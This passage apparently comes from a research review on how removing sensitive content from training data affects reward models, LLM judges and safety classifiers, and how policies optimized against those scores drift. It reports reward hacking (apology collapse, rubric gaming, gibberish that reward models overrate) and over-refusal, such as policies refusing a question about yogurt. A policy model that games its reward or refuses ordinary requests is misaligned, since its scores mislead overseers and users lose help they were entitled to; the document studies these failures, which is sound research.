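Sexual content, which both *Command A* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describe removing, probably has some of both problems. Explicit vocabulary is distinctive, so an overseer could recognize much of it as unfamiliar. But whether a scene is consensual often depends on ordinary words in context, and none of these experiments tested how well an overseer can make that distinction after filtering.

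### Giving the model the missing information

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge about these threats, while their general abilities stayed about the same. Some gaps in knowledge can be filled by putting the missing facts in the prompt.

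The researchers then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from a language model. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so they could find and use facts in a passage even though they had not learned them in pretraining. An overseer could likewise compare a response with a reference text in its prompt, such as dosing guidelines. A judge can do this fairly easily, while a scalar reward model would probably need training on inputs that include references.

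The test was easier than most oversight tasks, since the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. An overseer might have to compare two long answers that agree with the reference on most points but differ on a point the reference doesn't mention. The benefit also depends on what else developers have done to the base model. Models that had gone through circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, did poorly even with the answer in the prompt.

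Training on unrelated subjects did not restore the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' scores on biological threats stayed the same. Preference pairs about recipes or programming presumably would not supply the missing facts either.

Models can relearn filtered content from relevant data, but estimates of how much they need vary widely. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The models from *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning for up to 300 million tokens. The two studies filtered different subjects and measured different abilities. Predicting the next word of a paper depends partly on its style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, while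 answering questions about biological threats depends on particular facts.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works differently on knowledge and on propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning the facts. Propensities don't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge more effectively than narrower behaviours. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) provides some evidence that knowledge and propensities also differ inside the model. A method designed to erase factual knowledge by altering a model's internal representations worked poorly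 on toxicity, which the researchers found to be spread across many layers.

On this account, a reference text should help an overseer most when the overseer lacks facts, such as drug doses. It would probably help less with deciding whether a joke is abusive, because no short passage contains everything that judgment depends on. Researchers could test part of this without pretraining new models, because O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models. They could train a reward model on each, using identical preference pairs that leave out biology. They could then compare how the two reward models rank sound and unsound answers to biology questions, with and without a reference in the prompt.

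## How released reward models and judges score sensitive content

Some reward models score well on safety tests even though their developers removed unsafe content from the preference data. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot model, using 6,766 preference pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. It chose the right response 95.1% of the time on the safety section of RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models. The same Llama model scored 82.8% when prompted to act as a judge without further training, and GPT-4o scored 88.1%. These results are the strongest evidence that deleting sensitive content does little harm.

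### Good safety scores without safety data

The 95.1% model trained on helpfulness ratings from the same dataset before it trained on the pairs, and the researchers then adjusted its weights further in the direction that training had moved them. Models trained on the pairs alone scored between 90.5% and 94.6%, depending on the loss function. Switching from a judge to a scalar reward model also explains little of the improvement. When the researchers used the same data to train a model that names the better of two responses, which is close to what the judge does, it scored 93.1%.

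Wang and colleagues do not say why training on harmless comparisons helps with harmful requests. The most likely explanation is that Meta had already trained the base model to refuse such requests. Preference training would then only have had to turn the model's existing representation of good and bad responses into a score. In the two-feature example, the reward model would have inherited a hazard weight below −1.5, which is low enough for a refusal to outscore a detailed harmful answer. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only models, which did worse than chance on harmlessness in 2022, could inherit much less from their base models.

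Leakage could also have contributed. In Clymer and colleagues' experiments, replacing about 1% of the training examples often changed how a reward model generalized. Here, 1% of the training data would be about 62 pairs, which a filter could easily miss.

Results from the next dataset support the base-model explanation. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, some on parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and others on older datasets. They tested the models on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that varies the length and formatting of the responses.

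| Training data | Unsafe content | Accuracy on RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, code only | Filtered out | 89.8% |
| HelpSteer3, all English parts | Filtered out | 90.4% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | Filtered out | 94.1% |
| HelpSteer3, science and technology only | Filtered out | 94.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Filtered out | 93.8% |
| Skywork-Preference | Mixture includes safety data | 94.2% |
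| INF-ORM-Preference | Mixture includes safety data | 94.8% |

The last two datasets are mixtures that include WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. They did better than HelpSteer2-Preference by at most one point, and one did slightly worse than the science and technology data. The datasets differ in many other ways, which limits the comparison, but it gives no sign that safety data made much difference on this test.

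The code-only model was trained on comparisons between programming answers, yet it scored 89.8% on safety and only 65.5% on code. Wang and colleagues suggest that its code score suffered because their annotators cared about comments and style, while the benchmark tests only whether the code works. Programming comparisons contain almost nothing about harmful requests, so nearly all of the model's ability to score safety must have come from the base model.

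A preference for long answers may account for some of the differences in the table. Across all subjects, the English model chose the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the worse response was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Refusals are usually short, so a model that favours length would be more likely to rank a long harmful answer above a refusal.

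More recent reward models also do well. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model that Puri and Prakash retrained had scored 96.3% on RewardBench 2's safety section before the retraining. But its original training set was so large that the score is weak evidence of how a model performs without safety data.

### What a refusal test measures

Most items in RewardBench's safety section pair a refusal with a response that complies with an unsafe request. A reward model that always favoured refusals would get all of these items right. The test therefore measures the ability that a reward model is most likely to get from an instruction-tuned base model, because chatbot developers put a lot of work into teaching refusal.

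A reward model could score 95% on refusals and still prefer an answer about painkillers that recommends a fatal dose, or give a low score to a supportive reply to someone who feels depressed. HelpSteer3 leaves out both kinds of question, so its reward models have little or no preference data on either.

A reward model can also favour refusals too much. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained policies to balance harmlessness against helpfulness, using a publicly released reward model for each. Both reward models were based on GPT-2 large, one trained on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the other on the helpfulness part. When harmlessness was given most of the weight, the policies refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?"

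The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while another harmlessness reward model, held out of training, gave them negative scores. The sign of a score means little by itself, but the policies learned to refuse while being trained to raise the first model's score, so that model presumably scored the refusals higher than an ordinary answer about yogurt.

The problem did not appear on BeaverTails, because its prompts really are harmful and a refusal is usually the right response. This reward model would score well on a safety test made up of similar prompts, and the test would not reveal the problem.

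Lee and colleagues also checked how often the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked two responses in the same order. On HH-RLHF prompts, the models agreed on only 26% of pairs, while two unrelated scorers would agree on about half. This fits Bai and colleagues' results for models trained on only one part of the dataset. The gap did much more damage here than in Nvidia's models, perhaps because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and had no safety training to pass on, though GPT-2 large is also about a hundredth of their size.

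### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Benchmarks test only the comparisons that someone thought to include. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tried to avoid this limit by scoring every possible single-token answer to a question. They gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with two billion parameters.

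Models that did similarly well on the benchmark could give very different scores, even when they came from the same developer. One such model, built on Gemma, gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words related to violence, such as "murderers" and "Hitler". Another, built on Llama, gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness had more influence on the Gemma model's training and helpfulness more on the Llama model's.

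Both models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people. The Llama model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06 and lower than almost every other token in its vocabulary. The Gemma model scored "blacks" at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. It gave "pathologist" the same score as "blacks". This is hard to explain as a moral judgement and suggests that the model gave low scores to words that often appear near unpleasant subjects.

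A group of people is an odd answer to the question, so a fairly low score would be reasonable, but it's harder to explain why such a word should score below tens of thousands of meaningless fragments. The researchers also used an automated search to find the lowest-scoring short sequences for the Gemma model. Sequences containing "Jews" were among the results both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. If the model had only treated the word as negative, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. The low scores on both suggest that the model penalizes the mention itself.

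Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with votes from a website where 12,515 people had chosen which of two items they ranked higher. The items were more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas from Wikipedia. Some of the differences between the scores and the votes are very large, although the voters were not a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not.

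| Item | Rank from human votes | Average rank across ten reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The reward models also disagreed with one another. Five put "Unconditional love" first, while one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, which means that two models ordered about 78% of item pairs the same way on average. A model's order matched the human votes for about 65% of pairs.

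Models and people agreed least about the items that people ranked lowest. They agreed on the order of about 60% of pairs among the 100 items that people ranked highest, but only about 54% among the 100 ranked lowest, where chance would give 50%. People put the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. A reward model trained on a dataset that discards comparisons between two bad responses would get few examples of this kind of ranking, though the study can't establish that this caused the weaker agreement.

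Christian and colleagues think that words for identity groups score badly because they appear too often in unsafe or rejected training examples. If so, the training data does cover these words, but in a skewed way. Suppose that 100 preference pairs each have one response containing a particular word, and people rejected that response in 80 of them because it was abusive. If the reward model has no way to recognize the abuse except the word, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the word's weight is

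$$w = \log\frac{20}{80} \approx -1.39$$

A harmless response containing the word would then lose to an equally good response without it 80% of the time. If a filter had deleted all 100 pairs, the weight would have stayed where the base model put it. Deleting all the examples can therefore be better than keeping a skewed set, as Chehbouni and colleagues' experiment with identity terms also suggests. Adding harmless examples of the word would correct the weight and keep the evidence about abuse.

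The study also found that common English words tend to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers adjusted for whether a word was positive or negative. They suspect that the base models' word probabilities affect the scores. If so, filtering a subject out of the pretraining data could lower the scores of its vocabulary simply by making those words less probable.

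A one-word answer has almost none of the context that a real response has. "Sex" is a poor reply to many prompts, for example, but a biology lesson needs the word. The rankings show strong associations inside the reward models, but they don't establish how those models would score a careful paragraph about sexual health or Jewish history.

### Guardrails do well on some categories and badly on others

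Safety classifiers are easier to test by subject. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 published safety policies from social networks, employers, regulators and other bodies. They used language models to turn the rules into over 100,000 test items, pairing content that breaks a rule with similar content that complies with it, and tested 19 guardrails on them.

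On Instagram's rules, the guardrails had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. About half of the items are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 0.667. Kang and colleagues report that, on social media generally, about 70% of flagged items were unsafe. If that rate held for these two categories, the guardrails would have flagged roughly 73% of the hate speech and 17% of the misrepresentation.

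Results also varied a great deal between guardrails and between fields. The table gives F1 scores for four of them.

| Guardrail | Messaging platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.585 | 0.835 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.711 | 0.679 | 0.904 | 0.850 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.865 | 0.802 |
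| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.033 |

Kang and colleagues take the uneven results as a sign that developers underrepresent some risks when they build guardrails. That is plausible, and later versions of a guardrail often do better on neglected subjects. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, F1 for misinformation under Instagram's rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But more coverage of one subject does not necessarily help with others. F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

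Some of the low scores probably have other causes. Microsoft may not have designed its general content filter to detect insider trading, in which case its score of zero in finance reflects a different definition of unsafe. Identity misrepresentation is also hard to detect from text alone. A message from someone claiming to be a bank employee could be genuine or fraudulent, and more training examples would not always help a model tell which.

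### Judges on financial advice

General-purpose language models have a similar weakness when they act as judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on two sets of requests paired with a chatbot's responses. In the first set of 300 pairs, the requests asked for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The second set of 56 pairs dealt with violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether the response was safe.

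The researchers measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges rated whether the English responses were safe, alpha was 0.60 for violence and related subjects but −0.04 for regulated advice and decisions. Their answers still matched 74% of the time on the regulated set because most of the judges rated nearly everything safe. This doesn't show that they could identify the same risky responses.

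Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the regulated responses as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges accepted most of them. People also disagree about whether language models should give this kind of advice, so the low alpha may partly reflect different policies rather than a failure to understand the advice.

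The chatbot often gave a bare verdict, such as a predicted credit score range, without warning about its limits. The researchers read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements and found that it often failed to flag the missing warnings, an error that is harder to defend than the others. In one case it marked the Hindi version of a response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but marked the English original safe. The judge was better at identifying what a response contained than at detecting what it left out, which is a serious weakness when an omission makes advice dangerous.

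Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to compare with, so their results measure consistency, not accuracy. All six judges also predate the current generation of models. Still, judges that disagree this much cannot all be right. A developer who used one to label the financial and legal questions that HelpSteer3 bans would get different preference data depending on the judge.

### Giving judges new facts or new rules

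A developer can try to correct a judge by changing its prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested two such changes on 13 judges, including three built for safety. They added facts a judge might lack, and they changed the definition of what counts as unsafe. For each change, they measured how many verdicts flipped and whether the new verdicts matched human labels.

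A test of new facts used 194 English prompts, written for the test, that contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, close to the end of most of the judges' training data. Prompts were often hard to classify as safe or unsafe without an explanation of the unfamiliar term. Adding a short definition raised F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10%, and some weaker models then did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Irrelevant definitions caused no notable drop, so the judges were using the content of the definitions, not just reacting to extra text.

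Explanations did not consistently help on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which depended on local knowledge. The researchers think most of the judges already knew the local terms.

New rules had much less effect. The altered policies could, for example, allow sexual content or treat neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. The judges mostly applied the boundary they had learned in training, even when the prompt specified a different one. Alloula and colleagues explain this in terms of prior beliefs. A definition can change a judge's verdict on a word that was absent from its training data because the judge has no strong prior about that word, but safety training has given it a strong prior about sexual content.

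This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities. A publisher of adult fiction who wants a judge to rank explicit scenes by quality would be trying to change a propensity, and the judge may still mark the scenes down for being explicit. A better policy in the prompt will not reliably fix that, so the publisher may need to train the judge on examples.

### Tracing a low score to its cause

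Outsiders usually can't tell whether a low score comes from deleted data. Christian and colleagues point out that developers document training data so poorly that it is difficult to connect a reward model's behaviour with any particular decision. The low rank of "Human sexual activity", for instance, has at least four possible explanations. Developers may have deleted sexual content from the preference data, or kept it mainly in rejected responses. The reward models may have inherited the low rank from their base models. Or they may have learned, sensibly, that sex is rarely a good answer to a short question with no context.

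These explanations would produce the same score but call for different remedies. New examples would help if the data had none, but if the existing examples were skewed, adding more like them would make the dataset worse. If the aversion came from the base model, a developer might need a different base model or enough preference data to override the aversion.

Good scores are just as hard to trace to their source. The code-only reward model's 89.8% on safety would look like evidence of safety data to anyone who didn't know what it had trained on. Even the preference data doesn't fully explain the score, which is partly due to Meta's safety training of the Llama base model. For reward models that companies keep private, outsiders often have neither the training data nor the scores.

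## What happens when a policy is optimized against the gaps

A policy in training writes new responses in every round, so it can start producing text that the reward model scores unreliably. Researchers first saw this happen in video games and, as recently as August 2026, saw it in a language model trained on a judge's scores.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Atari games keep their own score, so it is easy to check a learned reward against the true score. In an experiment from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), reprinted by Leike and colleagues, the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the reward model rated the agent's play more and more highly while the game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues attribute this to the freezing, which prevented people from correcting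 the reward model with new feedback once the agent had found a loophole.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, optimized policies against the smaller models' scores, and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. Its score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. The gold score then followed

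$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α describes how quickly optimization improves quality at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. (This β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) Both constants depend on the method and on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using batches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

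No content had been removed from these data, and coverage was good at the start because the pairs came from the policy's own responses to a broad range of instructions. Quality still fell once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. More data helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. In their model, a policy that may move by a KL divergence of at most K, using M comparisons, can improve its average true reward by no more than

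$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't help and risks overoptimization. Data buy extra room slowly, since ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats. The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results.

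If no comparison includes any response relevant to a prompt, the possible gain in this model is zero. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so labels on some responses carry no information about the others. Zero is too pessimistic a forecast for real reward models because they generalize, as the ones that scored well on safety without safety data suggest. But any gain a policy makes in a removed region has to come from the base model or from transfer, and collecting more comparisons on an unrelated topic, such as recipes, improves neither.

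Bai and colleagues ran into overoptimization on sensitive subjects. Early in their project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had risen into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where there were few examples, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range.

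The upper tail was thin because the crowdworkers' task was to find and mark the more harmful responses. Beyond the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of a very good reply to a harmful request. The team wanted the chatbot to explain what was wrong with the request, and perhaps talk the person out of it. With so few such replies to learn from, a policy could do little better than refuse or recommend a therapist. A filter that deletes every substantive response to a sensitive prompt would leave much the same gap. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, which rebalanced the policy's incentives but did not add the missing replies to the data.

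### Apologies and rubrics

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed. The paper gives this as a single example, without figures, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

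They don't attribute the error to a filter, but a filter could cause it. If filtering leaves only refusals to compare, people will usually prefer the polite ones, which are more likely to contain an apology.

Judges are open to the same problem, even when they grade against explicit criteria. In rubric training, each prompt has a list of criteria, a judge marks which ones a response meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 health prompts with physician-written rubrics. Both the training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

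Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. When the researchers trained a model on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46%.

"True quality" here means the rating of a better judge, which can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in either judge would move its curve up or down but wouldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that grows as the policy changes could, and they concede that the two curves alone can't rule this out. However, the model's answers also became more uniform and template-like late in training, which fits their explanation that it had found easy ways to meet generic criteria such as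 "well-organized".

One remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. With about half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Ignoring criteria at random makes the existing ones harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing one. If the rubric for a question about painkillers has no criterion about the maximum dose, no random subset of it will have one either.

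### Drift into unfamiliar text

Quality can fall because the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors about familiar text, so a drop doesn't by itself show that the policy has moved into unfamiliar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* by sorting the responses a policy wrote during training into two groups. A response is supported if every token in it could have come next in the reward model's training data, and unsupported otherwise.

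The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued. The researchers paired each response with one that the original policy had written for the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model and a gold model preferred the same response. The two models agreed on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported ones, which is close to chance.

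Optimization keeps only the responses with high scores, so near-random scores can cause harm even though they should be too low about as often as they are too high. In Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, a leading reward model gave random text an average score of −3.42 and good reference answers 17.48, but gave optimized gibberish 43.78. So a search can find unfamiliar text that a reward model overrates, even though the model doesn't overrate such text by default.

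The same could happen with removed content that scores badly on average. Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with removed content average −3, but their standard deviation is 2 because no training pair has narrowed their scores. If both follow normal distributions and the policy writes both kinds equally often, removed content makes up about 21% of the responses that score above 2 and 88% of those that score above 4. A developer who scored a hundred samples of the removed content would see mostly low scores and might conclude that the policy will avoid it. Light optimization would make the removed content less common, but strong optimization would make it more common.

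### KL penalties

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made it stop sooner. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, the penalty helps only if it stops the policy at the right distance, and the right distance for most prompts may be much too far for prompts about the removed content.

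Developers usually look at averages over all prompts, which can hide the problem. Suppose that on some prompts, a policy goes from giving a harmful answer 0.1% of the time to always giving it. The KL divergence on those prompts is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but if they make up 1% of the training set, the average rises by only 0.07 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

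Average quality can be just as misleading. If true reward falls by 3 points on the 1% of prompts in the gaps and rises by 0.5 on the rest, the average still rises by about 0.47, so a developer who measured average quality perfectly would keep training.

A stronger penalty would help, but it would also hold back improvement everywhere else, and developers sometimes choose a very weak one. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and kept the KL divergence below about 100, so the penalty never exceeded about 0.1 points. They suspected it was unnecessary. By comparison, the harmful answer in the two-feature example scored 1.5 points higher than the refusal.

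### Ensembles and novelty penalties

A developer can train the policy on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalize disagreement among them. This works when the models make different mistakes. Dai and colleagues note that all the models may make the same mistake on unfamiliar text. This is more likely when they share a base model and a filtered dataset.

Using different base models helps. In the two-feature example, suppose that five reward models, built on base models from five developers, start with hazard weights of −2, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.3. Their scores for the harmful answer are 0, 1.6, 1.8, 2 and 2.3. The average, 1.54, is still above the refusal's 0.5, but the lowest score, 0, is below it. Training on the lowest score needs only one reward model that gets a strongly negative hazard weight from its base model. But a good answer about depression will also score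 low if just one reward model wrongly penalizes it.

Measuring novelty with a single extra network takes less computation. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward model's score. They tested this with best-of-n on three sets of reasoning problems, having trained the small network only on responses to the first, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

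| Test | Reward model, best result at any n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with novelty penalty, n = 512 | Novelty penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty largely prevented the decline on GSM8K. The last row, BIG-Bench Hard, is more relevant to removed content. On this varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, choosing responses by the reward model's score alone reduced accuracy to 1.7%. Ignoring the score and choosing the most typical response gave 22.1%, twice the accuracy of combining score and typicality. When a reward model has learned very little about a subject, giving its scores any weight can make the chosen responses worse.

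The method works less well on deliberate gaps, though. Yu and colleagues trained the small network on the policy's responses because they were a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data. If the policy often writes the removed content, the small network will learn to treat it as typical and the penalty will be small. To catch a deletion, the developer would have to train the network on the filtered preference data instead.

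### Staying where the data are

Dai and colleagues' remedy, behavior-supported policy optimization, does use the reward model's training data. It works as follows:

1. Take the base model and attach a score layer, as for any scalar reward model, but keep the original layer that predicts the next token.
2. Train both on the preference data. The score layer learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, while the other layer learns to predict the text of the responses. The result is an estimate, b(a | s), of how likely token a is to follow the text s in the preference data.
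3. During policy training, keep a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after adding token a to text s. If b(a | s) is above zero, update Q in the usual way. Otherwise, set it to the lowest possible value.
4. Train the policy to favour tokens with high values, so that it learns to avoid the unsupported ones.

In symbols, where s′ is the text after adding the token, a′ is the next token and γ is a discount on later rewards, the update is

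$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since the method doesn't affect supported tokens, the policy can move far from its starting point as long as it stays within the kind of text the reward model trained on. Dai and colleagues prove that, with this method, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. They report that the method prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives in their experiments.

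The KL penalty's main fault is that it barely discourages removed content that the frozen copy of the model often writes. Behavior-supported optimization corrects this fault, since it can treat such content as off limits because the preference data no longer contain it.

How well this works depends on whether the removed content differs token by token from what remains. Instructions for synthesizing a poison contain chemical names that a filtered dataset would make very unlikely. But "take two tablets every six hours" and "take ten tablets every hour" use the same kinds of words in the same order, and a dataset with no medical advice could easily support both. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any implementation needs a cutoff, and the result in borderline cases depends on where it is set.

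The method is less reliable when the developer has deleted whole prompts. The network must then predict which tokens would follow a kind of prompt absent from the preference data. It would probably rely on what it learned in pretraining, and so could classify the removed content as supported. Where the method does work, it shares pessimism's drawback of blocking good responses of the removed kind, such as a well-written explicit scene for a novel.

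### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to ask people to judge the responses the policy now writes. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Training tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once to keep some variety.

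Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbots to those trained on the original data alone. The final reward model matched people's preferences on 74% of the original helpfulness comparisons, but on only 67% of comparisons between the newest policies' responses, probably because the differences between good responses are subtler.

Fresh labels do much less to close a deliberate gap if the developer runs the original filter on the new responses. Suppose a policy has drifted so far that 4,000 of its 10,000 new responses contain the kind of content that was removed. If the filter catches 95% of them, only 200 remain, and under rules like those for HelpSteer3, annotators would skip many of those. The new reward model would learn little about the drift, and the policy could continue in the same direction. The developer could at least notice the problem by comparing the number of discarded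 responses from one round to the next.

Some cheaper versions need no new labels. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training and retrained the reward model on the 2,000 existing pairs whose responses were most similar to the policy's outputs. In a small test with GPT-2, the policy from the best version won 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model had trained on 2,000 random pairs. But if the policy has started producing the kind of content that was removed, the most similar pairs left in the dataset are about something else.

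Huang and colleagues tested a version in which the reward model supplies its own labels. In each group of responses, they treated the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then retrained the final layer on those pairs. This raised the win rate of one policy on a chat benchmark from 32.6% to 33.9%, but lowered the win rate on a summarization task from 75.2% to 67.0%. Their full method, which also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, did better on both, but it too gets its labels from the reward model's scores. If a reward model overrates some removed content, these labels would confirm the error.

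*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey, warns more generally that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other can settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. One way to correct these blind spots is to use labels from people, or from a judge with different gaps. But someone then has to read and judge the removed content, which is often what the filter was meant to avoid.

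### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments deleted a defined class of content from preference data, trained a policy on the resulting scores, and measured whether the policy drifted towards that class. Bai and colleagues came fairly close when they trained some policies for helpfulness alone. People found these far easier to provoke into harmful replies than policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But many of the training prompts came from the preference data, so the helpfulness-only policies were presumably trained on few harmful requests. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of bad scores from the effect of missing prompts.

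A cleaner experiment would start with two reward models that differ only in whether their training data included the class of content being studied. Advice about medicines would be a reasonable choice, since it is fairly easy to recognize, it can be good or bad, and pharmacists can check it. The researchers would then train a policy on each reward model's scores, with the same starting point, prompts, KL penalty and number of steps. Some prompts should ask for advice about medicines directly, and others, such as a question about sleeping badly, should only leave room for it.

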